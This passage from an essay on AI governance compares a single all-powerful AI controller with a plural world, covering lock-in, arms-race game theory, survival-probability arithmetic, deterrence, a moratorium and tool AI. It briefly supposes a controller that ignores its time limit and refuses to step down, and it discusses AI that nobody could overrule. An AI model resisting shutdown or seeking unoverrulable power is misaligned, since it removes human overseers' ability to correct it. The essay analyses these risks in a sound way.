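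Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig reply that AI may weaken this argument, because it can turn much local know-how into data and process far more data than a planning ministry could. A central planner might then do better at decisions that people on the spot used to make best. The reply works well for the failing machine, because a sensor can send the machine's vibration readings to a computer anywhere. It works less well when people have a reason to hide what they know, or when the knowledge does not exist until somebody tries something. For example, nobody knew how much people would want smartphones until companies sold them.

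Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* applies a similar argument to whole technologies. For example, people may not be able to settle in theory whether industrial or more ecological production works better, and may have to build both and compare them. A controller could permit such experiments. But if it imposed one rule on the whole world, there would be no country with a different rule to compare with.

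A guardian that only prevented mass murder would need much less knowledge than one that also tried to end disease and shortages, as the Nanny would, but it would still have to tell dangerous research from harmless research. If 100 out of a million research projects were dangerous, and the guardian judged 99 per cent of each kind correctly, it would stop 99 dangerous projects and about 10,000 harmless ones. It could make fewer mistakes by consulting people who understood each project, but those people would have to trust it enough to tell the truth.

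Hayek's argument is therefore a strong objection to a controller with wide duties but only a weak one to a controller with narrow duties. But a narrow controller would also do less good. It might prevent an engineered plague while leaving companies and governments free to replace people with AI as they compete, so gradual disempowerment could continue.

### Protections and mistakes that last

*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI could allow an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Human institutions change partly because their founders die and their successors want something else. An AGI need not die, and its designers could store a detailed record of its goals, or a digital copy of a mind that understands them, in many places. If the working copies began to drift from those goals,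 the institution could replace them. If it was unsure how an old rule applied to a new case, it could consult the stored record or mind.

Storage would not be the weak point. Suppose the institution keeps eleven copies of the goals, each with a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in any year, and every year it compares them and repairs any that differ from the majority. The goals are lost only if at least six copies fail in the same year. The chance of this is about one in 2.3 billion in any year, or about 0.04 per cent over a million years. These figures assume that copies fail independently, so the institution would have to avoid storing them all with the same software or in the same region.

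Palladium disputes that any ruler could remain this stable. It argues that a powerful agent changes the world until the concepts in its goals no longer fit the world, much as "liberty" has become harder to interpret since the eighteenth century. It also argues that the agent's departments would develop rival interests, as armies and ministries do, with no outside enemy to unite them. Finally, it cites results in logic, such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, as a sign that no system can fully predict its own behaviour.

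The results in logic are weak evidence, because they limit what a formal system can prove, not how long a machine can keep working. Rivalry between departments is common among people but might be rarer among copies of one AI that share the same goals. The point about concepts is harder to answer, because even a perfect record of a ban on "weapons of mass destruction" would not settle whether the ban covered a machine invented 500 years later. A stored mind could decide, but it would have no experience of the world it was judging.

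If Palladium is right, the controller's protection will eventually fail, perhaps in a war between its own parts. If Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are right, the protection could last, but so could its designers' mistakes. A controller installed in 1800 with the values of most governments of the time would have defended slavery, and might still be defending it today. Some protections, such as a ban on engineered plagues, are worth keeping for ever, but it is much harder to identify a complete set of goals that no later generation will want to change.

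A time limit, such as the one Goertzel proposes for his AI Nanny, is the obvious safeguard. It would limit the harm from a controller that, for example, defined dangerous research too strictly but otherwise obeyed its instructions. However, a controller whose fault also affected its willingness to step down might ignore the limit. The Nanny is also supposed to hand power to a more intelligent AI, so the limit would only postpone the problem of choosing goals for an AI that nobody could overrule.

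### The race to build it

The controller would have to come to power before it could protect anyone, and several armed states might refuse to obey it. Katzke and Futerman examine what would happen if the United States raced to build a superintelligence before China did. They adopt, without endorsing, the assumptions that advocates of a race need, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments would understand this and care above all about their own survival.

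On these assumptions, a race is very dangerous. A government that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a strong reason to attack its rival's data centres before the project is finished. If its spies can steal the technology, it may not need to attack, but then the leading country never gains a secure advantage. An AI could gain such an advantage only by improving extremely fast, which would leave its developers little time to work out how to control it. Even if the project succeeded completely, it would give a few people enough power to overthrow their own democracy.

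Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it could rely on the other to do the same. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for each country if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the chance that the other country holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. Even inspections that are far from perfect could provide that much confidence.

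The result depends on racing alone being worth so little. If it were worth 11, each country would do better by racing whatever the other did, and they would be in a prisoner's dilemma. A government that thinks superintelligence will be easy to control might well value racing alone that highly. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational for a state that cares only about its own survival. In it, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own AI, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it builds the AI.

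Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat these values as variables. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that harms both. The choice depends on how far one state is ahead, how much the winner gains over the loser, how sure they are that anyone can build superintelligence, and the cost of losing control of it. Four situations can arise:

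- Both states pause, because racing is too dangerous whatever the other does.
- Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
- Both would rather pause together than race, but each needs to trust the other.
- The leader pauses and the state behind it races to catch up.

A simplified version with two equally capable states shows how the severity of a catastrophe affects the choice to pause. Count a safe victory as 1, a safe defeat as 0 and a catastrophe as −*C*. If both states pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely, which is worth 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses has an 85% chance of winning and a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, which is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*. Pausing is better if *C* is above about 2.3. If the winner shared enough of the benefits to make defeat worth 0.3, pausing together would be worth 0.65 and the threshold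 would fall to about 1.3. A promise to share the gains from AI can therefore make a pause easier to sustain. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that a smaller winner's advantage leaves more room for a pause.

The model has two important weaknesses. First, Roussel and colleagues take the 15 per cent from surveys of AI researchers' opinions, not from measurements of risk. Second, governments act on the harm they expect, which may differ from the actual harm. Roussel and colleagues argue that public and expert concern is rising, but a poll of worried citizens does not show what a president or a general will do. If two governments disagree about whether anyone can control superintelligence, one may see a reason to pause and the other a reason to race. The loss of shared reality could cause such a disagreement even if a pause would be best for both.

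Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a race would provoke an attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and neither Washington nor Beijing would lightly bomb a nuclear-armed rival over research that seems harmless. But war could begin by mistake. Nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so both sides might think they would win, and one might not know that the other had already hacked its systems. A race would also raise tensions over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, but that an American sprint might prompt it to.

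States could avoid a race by building the controller together. A common objection is that governments able to agree on this could agree on safety without a controller. The best reply is that making an agreement once may be easier than keeping it for centuries. A treaty with a 99 per cent chance of surviving each year would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred years. A jointly built controller could enforce the treaty even after its signatories had fallen out. But the prospect of permanent enforcement would make the original agreement harder to reach, because each government would know that it might never be able to leave.

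### When the gamble would pay off

A controller involves a large risk at the start in exchange for less risk later, so its value depends on how long the later period lasts. For illustration, let a plural world have a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe every year. The controller has a one-off 30 per cent chance of failure, which covers bad goals, capture by a dictator and a war over its construction. If it succeeds, the remaining risk is 0.1 per cent a year. After *t* years, the chances of survival are

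plural world: 0.99*ᵗ*

controller: 0.7 × 0.999*ᵗ*.

The controller and the plural world are equally likely to have kept civilisation safe after about 39 years, at about 67 per cent each. The plural world has the better chance before then, and the controller has the better chance afterwards. After a century, the controller's chance is 63 per cent and the plural world's is 37 per cent.

This result assumes that the plural world never becomes safer. If its annual risk begins at 1 per cent but falls by a twentieth each year, as people develop vaccines, inspections and better safeguards, the total risk over all future time is only about 18 per cent.

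| Years from now | Plural world, constant risk | Plural world, falling risk | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 92% | 69% |
| 39 | 68% | 84% | 67% |
| 100 | 37% | 82% | 63% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% | 57% |

In the falling-risk case, civilisation's chance of survival is always lower under a controller than in a plural world. The same is true whenever the plural world's total future risk is at most 20 per cent, because its chance of survival stays at or above 80 per cent, while the chance under a controller starts at 70 per cent and declines. Whether a plural world can keep reducing its risks therefore matters more than how dangerous it is today. If the loss of shared reality prevents people from learning from near misses, the risk may stay constant or rise, which strengthens the case for a controller.

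The calculation also treats every catastrophe as permanent. A plural world might recover from many of its disasters, while a failed controller could prevent recovery for as long as it lasted. If only one in five of the plural world's catastrophes was permanent, its yearly risk of permanent loss would be 0.2 per cent, and the controller would take about 356 years to make up for its one-off risk. But if its designers could reduce that one-off risk from 30 to 10 per cent, and the plural world's risk of permanent loss was 1 per cent a year, the controller would take only about twelve years.

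People could also build the controller later. Waiting ten years would expose them to the plural world's risk for that time, nearly 10 per cent in the original example. The delay would still be worthwhile if research during those years reduced the controller's one-off chance of failure from 30 per cent to below about 23 per cent. People might also find that they never need a controller, whereas installing one may be impossible to undo.

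### Deterrence, a moratorium and tools

Hendrycks and colleagues propose to preserve a balance between several powers through "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", modelled on nuclear deterrence. A state that sought complete dominance through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps with cyberattacks at first and eventually with strikes on its data centres. To keep the threat stable, they recommend agreed steps of escalation and data centres that are far from cities and open enough for rivals to see what is going on inside. Since deterrence would not stop terrorists, they also want governments to track advanced chips and protect powerful models from theft.

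This system doesn't require a supreme ruler or trust in an AI's goals. But Rendall and colleagues note that cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival's programme, and a state may not believe a nuclear power's threat to go further. States would also have to recognise forbidden projects correctly. They could attack a harmless data centre because of a false report, or fail to act on a true report because they didn't believe it.

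A moratorium on superintelligence would remove the reason for such attacks while it lasted. Katzke and Futerman think states could verify it fairly well, because training a superintelligence would at present require enormous data centres that other countries could see from outside. Inspectors could focus on these data centres and leave ordinary military and commercial AI alone. Verification would become much harder if developers learned to train such a system on less hardware or across many small sites. A moratorium also would not affect existing AI, including systems that persuade people, answer their questions about the news and replace them at work.

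The third alternative is to build powerful AI that remains a tool. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence in one system. An AI that designs drugs may be far more intelligent than any chemist at that task but unable to do anything else. Aguirre wants legal limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, enforced partly through security features in the chips. Companies whose systems combined all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, and those that built more limited systems would have some protection from lawsuits.

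Tools could provide part of what people want from a guardian, such as faster vaccines and better detection of new diseases, without giving one machine power over everyone. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect strong incentives to build agents that act by themselves, and a government could use excellent tools to oppress people. Limits on computing power would also have to tighten as developers learned to do more with less of it. Tools alone would not make rival states trust one another, so they would probably have to be combined with a moratorium or deterrence.

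Mistakes in any of these arrangements could be disastrous, especially if deterrence led to a nuclear war. But people could ordinarily change the arrangements. Governments could end a moratorium that turned out to be unnecessary, or relax a limit that blocked useful medicine. Aguirre allows that humanity may one day choose to build more independent systems that act like wise and powerful benefactors. He wants people to make that choice deliberately and together, once they understand such systems well enough and have institutions that can govern them.
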